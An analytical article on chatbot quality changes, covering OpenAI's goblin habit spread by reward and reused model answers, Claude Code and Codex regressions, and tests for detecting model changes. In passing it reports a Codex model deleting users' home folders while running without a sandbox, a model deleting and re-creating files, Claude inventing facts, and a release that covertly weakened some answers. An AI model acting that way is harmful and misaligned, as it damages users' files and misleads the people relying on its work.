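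When the model was trained to mention goblins only under a persona, the habit hardly spread to conversations without that persona. It did spread when the model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt. That earlier training had brought the rate of goblin mentions in conversations without the persona to 46.4%, and the persona training raised it by about 22 percentage points, to 68.0%.

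If large models trained by reward behave similarly, OpenAI's models may already have had a slight tendency to mention goblins in ordinary conversation, which the Nerdy reward then strengthened. The goblin in Ace Linguist's records from March 2025 would be consistent with this, though a single conversation is little evidence of how common the habit was.

### How the model's answers became training data

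OpenAI also described a feedback loop that could spread the habit further. The reward favoured a playful style, and some high-scoring answers mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins more often in the answers it wrote during training. OpenAI used model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate good responses. These examples made the model even more likely to mention goblins.

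In 2025, OpenAI already routinely trained new models on answers from earlier ones. If engineers reuse an answer that mentions goblins without the prompt that produced it, the next model learns the habit as part of its normal style.

A habit can spread quickly when each new model is trained on the previous model's answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and the scoring system picks those answers as training examples twice as often as others. About 3.9% of the examples then mention a goblin. If the next model imitates the examples exactly and the process repeats, the share reaches 7.5% in the second round and 14% in the third. If the developer then removes the faulty reward but keeps collecting examples from its latest model, the share stays at 14%, because the model now mentions goblins at that rate without the reward.

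When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, it found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but judged most mentions of frogs legitimate, which required checking how the word was used as well as counting it. OpenAI did not say what proportion of the examples contained "goblin" or "gremlin", and it has not measured how much of the habit came from these examples rather than directly from the reward.

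### Why the habit survived in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring a personality removes a prompt but does not change the model's weights. If former Nerdy users saw goblins at the same rate as everyone else after the change, total goblin mentions would have fallen to about 34% of their earlier level (33.3 / 97.5), while other users would have seen as many as before.

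GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the goblin words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause of the habit, and its training examples already contained goblins. The increase is further evidence that the habit was in the weights, since the Nerdy prompt cannot have caused it.

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The model was already trained by then, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduced, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request. The line appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, and became public on the code-sharing site GitHub days before OpenAI explained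 it.

The instruction was in Codex's prompt, so people who used GPT-5.5 through other software could still see the habit. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes a user of OpenClaw, a program that delegates tasks to AI agents, who said the model "can't stop speaking of bugs as 'gremlins' and 'goblins'". Arena, a site where people compare different models' answers, said it gave GPT-5.5 no instruction about gremlins. It posted a chart of creature words in the answers of successive GPT models as confirmation of the habit.

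OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins. Anyone could use it to compare the same weights in the same product with and without the instruction. If the model started mentioning goblins again once the instruction was removed, that would show that the prompt had only suppressed the habit. OpenAI gave no figures from such a comparison.

#### A test that missed the habit

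*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post that quotes Arena's statement, also describes an hour of experiments that gave misleading results. Five GPT models each answered a set of short questions ten times. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2, an older model, chose "goblin" eight times out of ten as its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n".

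The author concluded that the results were evidence against training on human feedback as the cause, and leaned towards coding prompts that sometimes triggered the habit. A commenter later linked to OpenAI's report and said that Scott Alexander, a blogger quoted in the post, seemed to have been right. Alexander had guessed that a few of the people who rate answers liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. OpenAI did blame a reward, but did not say that human raters were behind it.

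The experiments were a poor test of this habit because the goblins appeared mainly as metaphors in explanations, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. Ten replies are also too few to detect the habit reliably, since a word that appears in 5% of replies will be absent from ten in a row about 60% of the time.

#### Removing the cause

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. Doing both was sensible, but if a later model didn't mention goblins, investigators couldn't tell from that which change had worked.

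Both the filter and the investigation depended on having a word to look for. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay from May 2026, argues that OpenAI noticed the problem only because it appeared as a single noun, which a text search can find. A reward could also change how often a model uses tools or how confident it sounds, and nobody would find that by searching for a word. The essay is right about detection, but its claim that such hidden effects are probably much more common than the visible ones is a guess, since nobody has counted them.

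OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, from June 2026, describes a broader check that the company runs before releasing a model. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. It then searches the new replies for unfamiliar faults and estimates how often they would occur in use. Because both models answer the same conversations, a rise in goblin mentions could not come from users talking more about fantasy games.

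## When the model is unchanged but its settings or prompts are not

OpenAI's instruction not to mention goblins changed how GPT-5.5 wrote in Codex, although the model's weights stayed the same. Changes to settings and prompts can also make a model worse. In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its programming assistant Claude Code to a default setting, a bug in how it handled conversation history, and a line in the system prompt. OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found small faults in the servers, the product and the model's behavior. In both cases, much of what went wrong was neither a serving problem nor a training problem.

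### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code assembles a prompt, sends it to Claude through Anthropic's API and runs the commands that Claude generates. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that reduced the quality of its work.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
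| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits that ran out early |
| A new prompt line limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The first two problems overlapped for nearly two weeks. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, but the deletion bug still affected some users' sessions. An engineer who read those users' complaints that week could have concluded that the effort setting had been harmless.

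#### What the unaffected API ruled out

Anthropic confirmed early on that its API and serving systems were working normally. New weights or broken servers should have made results worse for API customers too, so the engineers could concentrate on the settings, instructions and conversation history that Claude Code put into its requests. The same problems appeared in the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork, which presumably share code with Claude Code.

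This comparison has a weakness because API customers may send very different requests. For example, a programmer who asks one short question never returns to a session after an hour's break. A server fault that affected only long sessions with many tool calls could leave most API customers unaffected. The cleanest test is to capture a request from Claude Code, send it directly through the API, and then change one element at a time.

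#### Less reasoning by default

Recent Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the effort setting affects how much they write. Anthropic set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. Some users then waited so long for replies that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made medium the default.

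The setting worked as its designers intended. Anthropic expected a small loss of quality and misjudged how much users would mind. Its tests may also have understated the loss for people with difficult work. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and unaffected, while the success rate on the hard tenth falls from 60% to 40%. The average drops by only two percentage points, but someone who does only hard tasks succeeds a third less often.

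After the first complaints, Anthropic added notices and made the effort control more visible, but most users still kept the medium setting. The company reversed the change on 7 April, and Claude Code now uses high effort by default, or an even higher level for Opus 4.7.

#### Reasoning that kept disappearing

Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that Claude can see why it made a particular edit. Resuming a long session after a break takes a lot of computation, because the servers discard their cached results after a period of inactivity and then have to process the whole history again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a session with 900,000 tokens, where one message after an hour's break could use up a significant part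 of a customer's usage limit.

On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code keep deleting it with every later request, leaving only the most recent block. After five more turns with one block of reasoning each, Claude should have had at least those five blocks, but it had only the last. A message that arrived while Claude was using a tool also started a new turn, which could delete the reasoning behind the work in progress.

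The change was supposed to save money, but the bug made sessions more expensive. A cache helps only while the text matches what the servers processed before, so each deletion forced them to process part of the history again. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits early. Complaints about the limits could have been a clue to the bug, since lower effort and shorter answers should both have reduced usage.

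Two unrelated changes hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers. One was a server experiment with message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even an engineer using the public version could miss it. The bug could also appear only after a session had been idle for an hour. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

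Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open at the time and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones. It is unclear how many customers had the bug, and Anthropic gave no figure. If the display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, it presumably protected many customers.

#### A line that limited length

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic tried to make it briefer through training, prompting and changes to the display. One new line in Claude Code's system prompt told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task required more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal tests.

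During the investigation, the engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. If the score rises when a line is removed, that line was lowering the score when combined with the others. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limits on 20 April.

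The result for Opus 4.6 is especially useful because the prompt line and the new model arrived on the same day, so anyone who saw worse code that week could reasonably have blamed the new weights. Opus 4.6's weights had not changed, so they could not explain a drop that depended on the prompt. Training still contributed indirectly, because Anthropic had written the line to restrain a habit of Opus 4.7.

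A 3% drop is hard to measure. If a model solves 70% of 500 independent tasks, its score typically varies by about two percentage points by chance, and the difference between two such scores varies by about three. With 5,000 tasks, the difference would typically vary by about one point. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or say whether the 3% meant percentage points. Chance is a less likely explanation because the results for two models agreed, but one bad result among many evaluations is weaker evidence than a bad result on a test chosen in advance.

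Removing one line at a time can also miss overlapping causes. If two instructions each make a model too brief, removing either one may change nothing, so both will look harmless. Anthropic wrote that the length limits caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, so that line could have a larger or smaller effect in a different prompt.

### Codex in October 2025

Complaints about Codex had increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched a model for it called GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of a decline in its main product figures or its staff's own use, but it assigned some of its best engineers to look for one. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, described their week of work. (Tibo is Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex.)

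The engineers first moved all employees to the setup that customers used. They also removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn pieces of code on or off, to reduce the number of possible causes. Removing the flags was sensible, but it may have fixed a problem without anyone identifying it, since OpenAI reported no separate test of each flag. An improved feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had served it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. A small group then proposed possible causes and tested them one by one.

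| Finding | Evidence | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Some older hardware gave slightly worse results | Evaluations on each type of hardware, with some support from data on which users kept coming back | Removed the hardware |
| Codex became less accurate after summarising long conversations | Evaluations | Improved the summaries and warned users |
| The model sometimes deleted and re-created a file when an edit failed | Users' reports | Planned limits on risky edits and better training |
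| The model retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits | Examples from users' feedback | Planned better training |
| Some answers changed language in mid-sentence | A bug in the sampling code, in under 0.25% of sessions | Began preparing a fix for release |

The problems with old hardware and the switches between languages were serving faults. The sampling bug was in code that restricts which tokens the model can choose so that its output fits a required structure. The bug left the model continuing a sequence unlike those it was trained on, and one English answer about a program ended in Korean. The file deletions and repeated attempts came from the model itself, which OpenAI had designed to be very persistent.

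The summaries are harder to classify. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, Codex has the model summarise it and starts again from the summary. Accuracy was lower in sessions with more summaries, and a growing share of sessions had at least one. Average quality could therefore decline even in a week when OpenAI changed nothing. If Codex completes 80% of tasks without a summary and 70% with one, and the share of sessions with a summary rises from 10% to 40%, the overall rate falls from 79% to 76%.

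OpenAI also tested several possible causes that turned out to be harmless. In evaluations, it found no regression from two months of prompt changes, from web search or from successive versions of the Codex program. Engineers reviewed more than 100 changes to the API that Codex uses and compared the tokens that had reached the model over several months. They found two extra newlines around the tool descriptions and concluded that these did not affect performance.

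OpenAI found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. It blamed a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time, and assigned a dedicated team to continue the investigation permanently.

#### The regression that the investigation missed

In January 2026 an outside developer, johnzfitch, reported a fault that had been in Codex during OpenAI's investigation. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces it to version 0.43.0, which OpenAI released on 1 October 2025. Starting with that version, Codex deleted certain environment variables when it started. Environment variables are settings that one program passes to the programs it launches, and the deleted ones tell a program where to find shared libraries of code.

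Some of the tools that Codex ran on users' computers could no longer find their fast mathematical libraries or the software for their GPUs. Often they switched to something slower without reporting an error. In johnzfitch's test of a mathematical library, a calculation that should have taken 0.239 seconds took 2.71 seconds, about 11 times as long. For some GPU work, johnzfitch reported a slowdown of 100 to 300 times but didn't give the timings.

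johnzfitch opened GitHub issue 8945 on 8 January, and the next day OpenAI merged a fix that removed the code responsible. The fix cited both this issue and an earlier one, number 8472. OpenAI explained there that it had added the code as a sensible precaution, not in response to a known security problem. In the notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI put the slowdown at more than tenfold and thanked johnzfitch by name. These records confirm the cause and the rough size of the effect, but not the much larger GPU figures or the number of people affected.

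The fault cannot explain the first complaints, which began two weeks before the faulty release, and it affected only people whose tools depended on the missing variables. But it may explain some of the long waits that OpenAI attributed to the model's persistence. A tool that takes 11 times as long is likely to exceed its time limit, and a persistent model will then try again with a longer limit.

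OpenAI had compared versions of Codex from before and after 1 October and seen no regression. Its test machines probably did not need the missing variables. Codex deleted the variables before most of its logging began, and it gave no warning. The code that did this was also absent from debug builds, which engineers use to look for faults, so the problem would not have appeared in them.

This fault could make Codex worse even when the weights, servers and prompt were all in order, because the problem was in what the user's own computer sent back. A later Codex problem combined a setting with a mistake by the model. In July 2026 Sottiaux explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). In most cases, the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a program can change. The model tried to redefine the variable that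 points to the user's home folder so it could work in a temporary one, but deleted the home folder by mistake. Either a more careful model or a sandbox could have prevented the loss.

### The suspicion of deliberate weakening

Many users believed that Anthropic had weakened Claude on purpose to save computing power. ChatGPT users made a similar accusation in 2023, when they thought GPT-4 was getting "dumber", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release. Anthropic has made a broader denial, saying that it never intentionally degrades its models.

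Anthropic did have a motive to save computing power in secret. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a series of outages and stricter usage limits at busy hours. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), the company said that demand had stretched its infrastructure. An OpenAI executive had also written in a memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power, though OpenAI is a competitor with an interest in saying so. But a shortage also explains the rationing that Anthropic was doing openly, such as usage limits, so it is weak evidence that the company was doing anything in secret.

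Anthropic lowered the default effort level deliberately, and the change saved computing power. People disagree about how openly Anthropic made the change and for whose benefit. Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, called medium effort a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users. He said Claude Code showed users a dialog that announced the change and let them opt out, and displayed the effort level the first few times they opened the program. Anthropic also listed the change in its public changelog.

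This cheaper default was announced, so unlike with a secret weakening, users could in principle learn of it and reverse it. But one programmer replied to Cherny that they had not known about the change until the quality of the work "nosedived", and had lost perhaps a day as a result. Nolan reported in mid-April that subscribers to the Pro versions of Cowork and the Claude desktop app could not change the default.

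The deletion of old reasoning also raised suspicions. A commenter quoted by InfoQ thought that Anthropic had wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions and was using faster replies as an excuse. Anthropic did give cost as one of its reasons, although it described this as the user's cost. But the damage came from the repeated deletions, which are unlikely to have been a secret attempt to save computing power because they made the servers process more text than necessary.

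#### A model that Anthropic did weaken out of sight

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model designed to give weaker answers to some requests without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the restriction covered work on developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers build dangerous systems. It had disclosed the restriction in the model's 319-page safety document but not in the launch announcement. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible.

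This shows that a company can weaken selected answers without users being able to see it, and may consider this justified. It does not show that Anthropic weakened Claude Code to save money two months earlier. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that users who noticed a decline could not tell a general regression from a hidden restriction that had grown wider. After the reversal, Claude openly passed such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. One researcher who commented on the essay said this happened while they were checking the mathematics in a paper, and that they would not have known without the notice because the work was still good.

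#### What evidence could decide the dispute

Individual complaints can't establish whether a chatbot has changed. The user who posted *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* on OpenAI's forum admitted that the impression was subjective and not backed by solid evidence. A hidden change could produce that impression, but so could a week in which the user happened to get worse responses by chance.

A better test would send the same tasks through the API at busy and quiet hours, with the same effort setting each time. If Claude reasoned less or scored lower whenever demand was high, the decline would probably be related to load. That wouldn't prove intent, since an accidental fault can depend on load too. One of Claude's serving bugs in 2025, for example, appeared only at certain batch sizes. If the results showed no difference, a large general decline at busy hours would be unlikely, but a restriction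 on three requests in 10,000 could easily go undetected.

Only evidence from inside the company could prove intent. Server records could show which model, numerical precision and effort setting each request received, and internal messages could show who approved a change and why. An auditor with access to both could check a company's denial. Anthropic's postmortem includes no such records, and the critics quoted by Nolan and InfoQ offer none.

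### The limits of companies' own reports

A company's first explanation may be wrong even if its staff believe it. In early April 2026, Cherny responded to an analysis of session logs by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, and pointed to the medium effort setting and a display change that hid Claude's reasoning without reducing it. By then the deletion bug had been active for more than a week, and Anthropic had not yet announced it. Some users later said the company had "gaslit" them by implying that nothing was wrong.

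The final report may also leave out a cause that the company had seriously considered. About five hours after that first reply, bcherny reported on five more transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. Claude had written no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as the version number of a payment service's API. bcherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature introduced with Opus 4.6 that lets the model decide how long to reason, and suggested switching it off. One user said this helped enormously, but the user who had sent the transcripts still got poor results.

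Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April does not mention adaptive thinking as a cause. The company may have investigated it and found nothing, or may have treated it as a separate problem. If Cherny's suspicion was right, some bad answers came from how the model selected when to reason, and Willison's conclusion that the models were not to blame was partly wrong.

InfoQ also reports two things that the postmortem leaves out. Users had found that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, which was visible only in detailed logs. Another user reported that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal, though these may have been different lines from the one Anthropic withdrew. That user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits at once and saw better results. InfoQ takes this as support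 for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the script changed too many things to show that the length limits were responsible.

Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that Sottiaux acknowledged on 15 May 2026 that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and said a day later that they were fixed. Such a notice may reassure customers, but it gives outsiders too little detail to judge whether the bugs explain the complaints.

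A company's admission of a fault is generally more believable than its claim that something was working. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing a bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, but it had an obvious interest in saying that its models and servers were sound. Even a frank report can be incomplete, as OpenAI's was in October 2025. An outsider could correct that report because the Codex program's code is public. Customers have no comparable way to check Anthropic's claim that the code running Claude on its servers was working normally, because that code is not public.

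## What outsiders can measure without access to the model

Customers can't inspect a chatbot's weights or servers, but they can send it the same questions at different times and compare the answers. With enough questions, they can tell that something has changed but rarely what, as an early dispute about ChatGPT illustrates.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked the models to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime, and reported a steep fall in GPT-4's accuracy. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, and the study seemed to confirm it.

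Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. Models acquire their capabilities in the long first stage of training, which developers don't repeat. Later fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, affects which capabilities a model displays. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On a test made up only of primes, this change in guessing looks like a collapse in mathematical ability.

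Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this balanced set, and the June GPT-4 was close to that, since it called 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper's text says 99.7%, but the two figures it adds together come to 98.7%.)

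The choice of composites probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the March version's 84.0% and the finding that it merely guessed. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor and more than half are even. A model that spots small factors and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' composites and terribly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

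GPT-4 had also largely stopped reasoning on this task. Its average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. The instruction to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June. People who relied on that instruction had lost this benefit, regardless of what the model could still do with a different prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and point out that changed behaviour can break a customer's software just as lost capability can.

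Either new weights or a hidden instruction to be brief could have produced the short answers, so the answers alone don't show why GPT-4 had changed. New training was the natural explanation because OpenAI offered the two versions as separate, dated snapshots, which the researchers knew before they asked any questions.

### Comparing samples of text

A score of right and wrong answers ignores most of what a model writes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. They collect replies to the same prompts from a hosted service and from a trusted copy of the model, then count the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same token. Their statistic is

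D = (average matches within the trusted sample) + (average matches within the service's sample) − 2 × (average matches between the samples).

If both samples come from the same model, D should be close to zero. In an invented example, two trusted replies typically match at 12 of 50 positions, and so do two replies from the service, but a trusted reply and a service reply match at only 9. D is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain a value that large, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time.

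In trials with 25 prompts and 250 replies per sample, the test detected watermarked or quantized models with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory and computing. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. An alarm can therefore result from a host's cost-saving changes or from new training.

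In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. Meta publishes these models' weights, so the researchers could generate trusted samples themselves. They flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from their samples at both full and 16-bit precision, and 11 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and their replies seemed to vary less than they should have. Either a lower temperature or different weights could cause that, and D can't distinguish between the two causes.

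A large D also does not mean that a service is worse. On a programming test, D explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. Auditors draw about 100 replies from their own copy of the model and rank the service's reply among them by probability. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to have any rank, so the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts.

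### Monitoring one token at a time

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token and record the logarithms of these probabilities. They repeat this before and after a suspected change and average each token's values for each period. Their statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. The repetition matters because rounding makes the probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed.

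One study compared three methods on 290 altered copies of five small models. In the table, a score of 0.5 means that a method told altered models from originals no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that it separated them perfectly.

| Method | Replies per sample | Score | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 10, of one token each | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 1,000 short answers | 0.878 | $332 |
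| Gao and colleagues' test | 250, of 50 tokens each | 0.670 | $146 |

The log probabilities could reveal a single step of fine-tuning. Many of these changes were deliberately tiny, which helps explain why Gao and colleagues' test did worse here than in their own trials.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They counted a change only when the statistic they tracked rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply, so the study has no confirmed causes. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text. Such clues were rare, and the researchers say their method can't distinguish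 infrastructure changes from model updates.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model can switch which of the two it outputs. To find border inputs, they send random prompts three times each and keep those that get different answers. On most of the services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as with other text-only methods.

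Because of this sensitivity, a new type of chip that rounds numbers slightly differently might tip the same ties as new training, and users might not notice any difference in quality. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean the service has got worse.

Faults that affect only a few requests barely move an average, so detecting them requires another approach. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to catch providers that secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also alter outputs through temperature, repetition penalties or default system prompts, but these settings tend to shift the whole batch of replies. A substitute model instead adds individual replies that remain very unlikely under the advertised model. A fault on a few servers might leave a similar pattern. So would a gradual rollout of new weights, since only some requests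 would reach them at first, but not new weights installed on every server at once.

### The Claude Code logs of early 2026

Users rarely plan tests like these before they suspect a problem, but they may have old logs. On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo of AMD complained on GitHub that Claude Code "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks". TechRadar (2026) quotes Laurenzo saying that every senior engineer on the team had similar experiences. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. The user benvanik (2026) posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which states that Claude wrote it from Vanik's logs.

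The logs covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. The main measure was Claude's ratio of file reads to edits, since a careful programmer studies the surrounding code before changing it. This ratio fell from 6.6 in the first two weeks to 2.0 in mid-March. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

The analysis also estimated how much Claude reasoned after Claude Code stopped showing the reasoning. Each block of reasoning came with a signature, a string of characters whose length had closely tracked the length of the reasoning while both were visible. By this estimate, a typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

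The table sets the weekly ratio beside the changes that Anthropic disclosed.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Disclosed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 (logs start on the 30th) | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default with Opus 4.6 |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; reasoning hidden from some users |
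| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug starts deleting earlier reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 (logs end on 1 April) | |

According to the posting, hiding the reasoning caused the decline in quality, and the two matched "precisely". But in the posting's own figures, most of the decline came before the reasoning was hidden. bcherny replied that the change affected only the display, and pointed to adaptive thinking and the lower effort setting.

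The causes that Anthropic published three weeks later don't fit the logs well either. The earliest was the lower default effort, which began on 4 March, when the ratio had already fallen below half its starting level. The deletion bug overlapped with only the last week of data, and the limit on answer length came two weeks after the logs ended. The report's author, writing on Hacker News as noxa, also described running Claude with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. If those settings applied throughout, the lower default couldn't have affected these sessions.

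Anthropic may have missed a cause, or not counted adaptive thinking as one. The new model may also have edited more readily than its predecessor. Opus 4.6 arrived during the analysis's healthy baseline period, so the before-and-after comparison may mix two sets of weights. Vanik's workload also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more across ten projects in March, and different projects need different amounts of reading. Even within the baseline, the ratio fell from 21.8 to 6.3 in a week, though the first figure covers only a few days.

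The baseline is also small. The published percentages imply about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the later period. February's logs may be incomplete too, because they contain 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, and a prompt normally produces at least one request. That makes the posting's claim of an 80-fold rise in requests unreliable.

Another figure came from a script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" and made Claude continue. It fired 173 times after 8 March and, according to the posting, never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to these incidents, so the earlier zero isn't comparable with the later count. The breakdown by type of phrase adds up to 149 and the daily counts add up to 176, not 173.

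noxa believed that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to demand. The logs offer little support for this. After the reasoning disappeared from view, Claude's estimated reasoning was 17.7% shorter outside working hours, when rationing should have eased. The posting argued instead that the gap between the best and worst hours had widened from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold. The best hour had only 13 blocks of reasoning, however. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the gap is still about 2.6-fold.

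The analysis is good evidence that Claude Code worked differently for this user in March, but poor evidence about the cause. Anthropic later confirmed that the product had deteriorated. A fixed set of tasks would have removed the effect of Vanik's changing work. *AgentProv* (2026) describes such a test, which gives two services the same prompts and records how often each one chooses each tool. Its statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of frequencies.

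### Six tasks against thirty

On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench benchmark, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, moving it from second place to tenth. It called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, objected that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30 (VentureBeat, 2026). On the six tasks in both runs, Claude's score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of that drop came from a single fabricated answer, and nobody had repeated the task to see whether the model would fabricate again.

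Calcraft's objection removes the evidence for a large decline, but six tasks are too few to rule out a moderate one. The dates don't support BridgeMind's claim either. Anthropic had restored high effort on 7 April and fixed the deletion bug on 10 April, and it didn't add the length limits until 16 April. If BridgeMind ran the new test just before announcing it, none of the three published faults was active. If it used the API rather than Claude Code, none of them would have affected the test, whenever it was run.

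### How many questions a test needs

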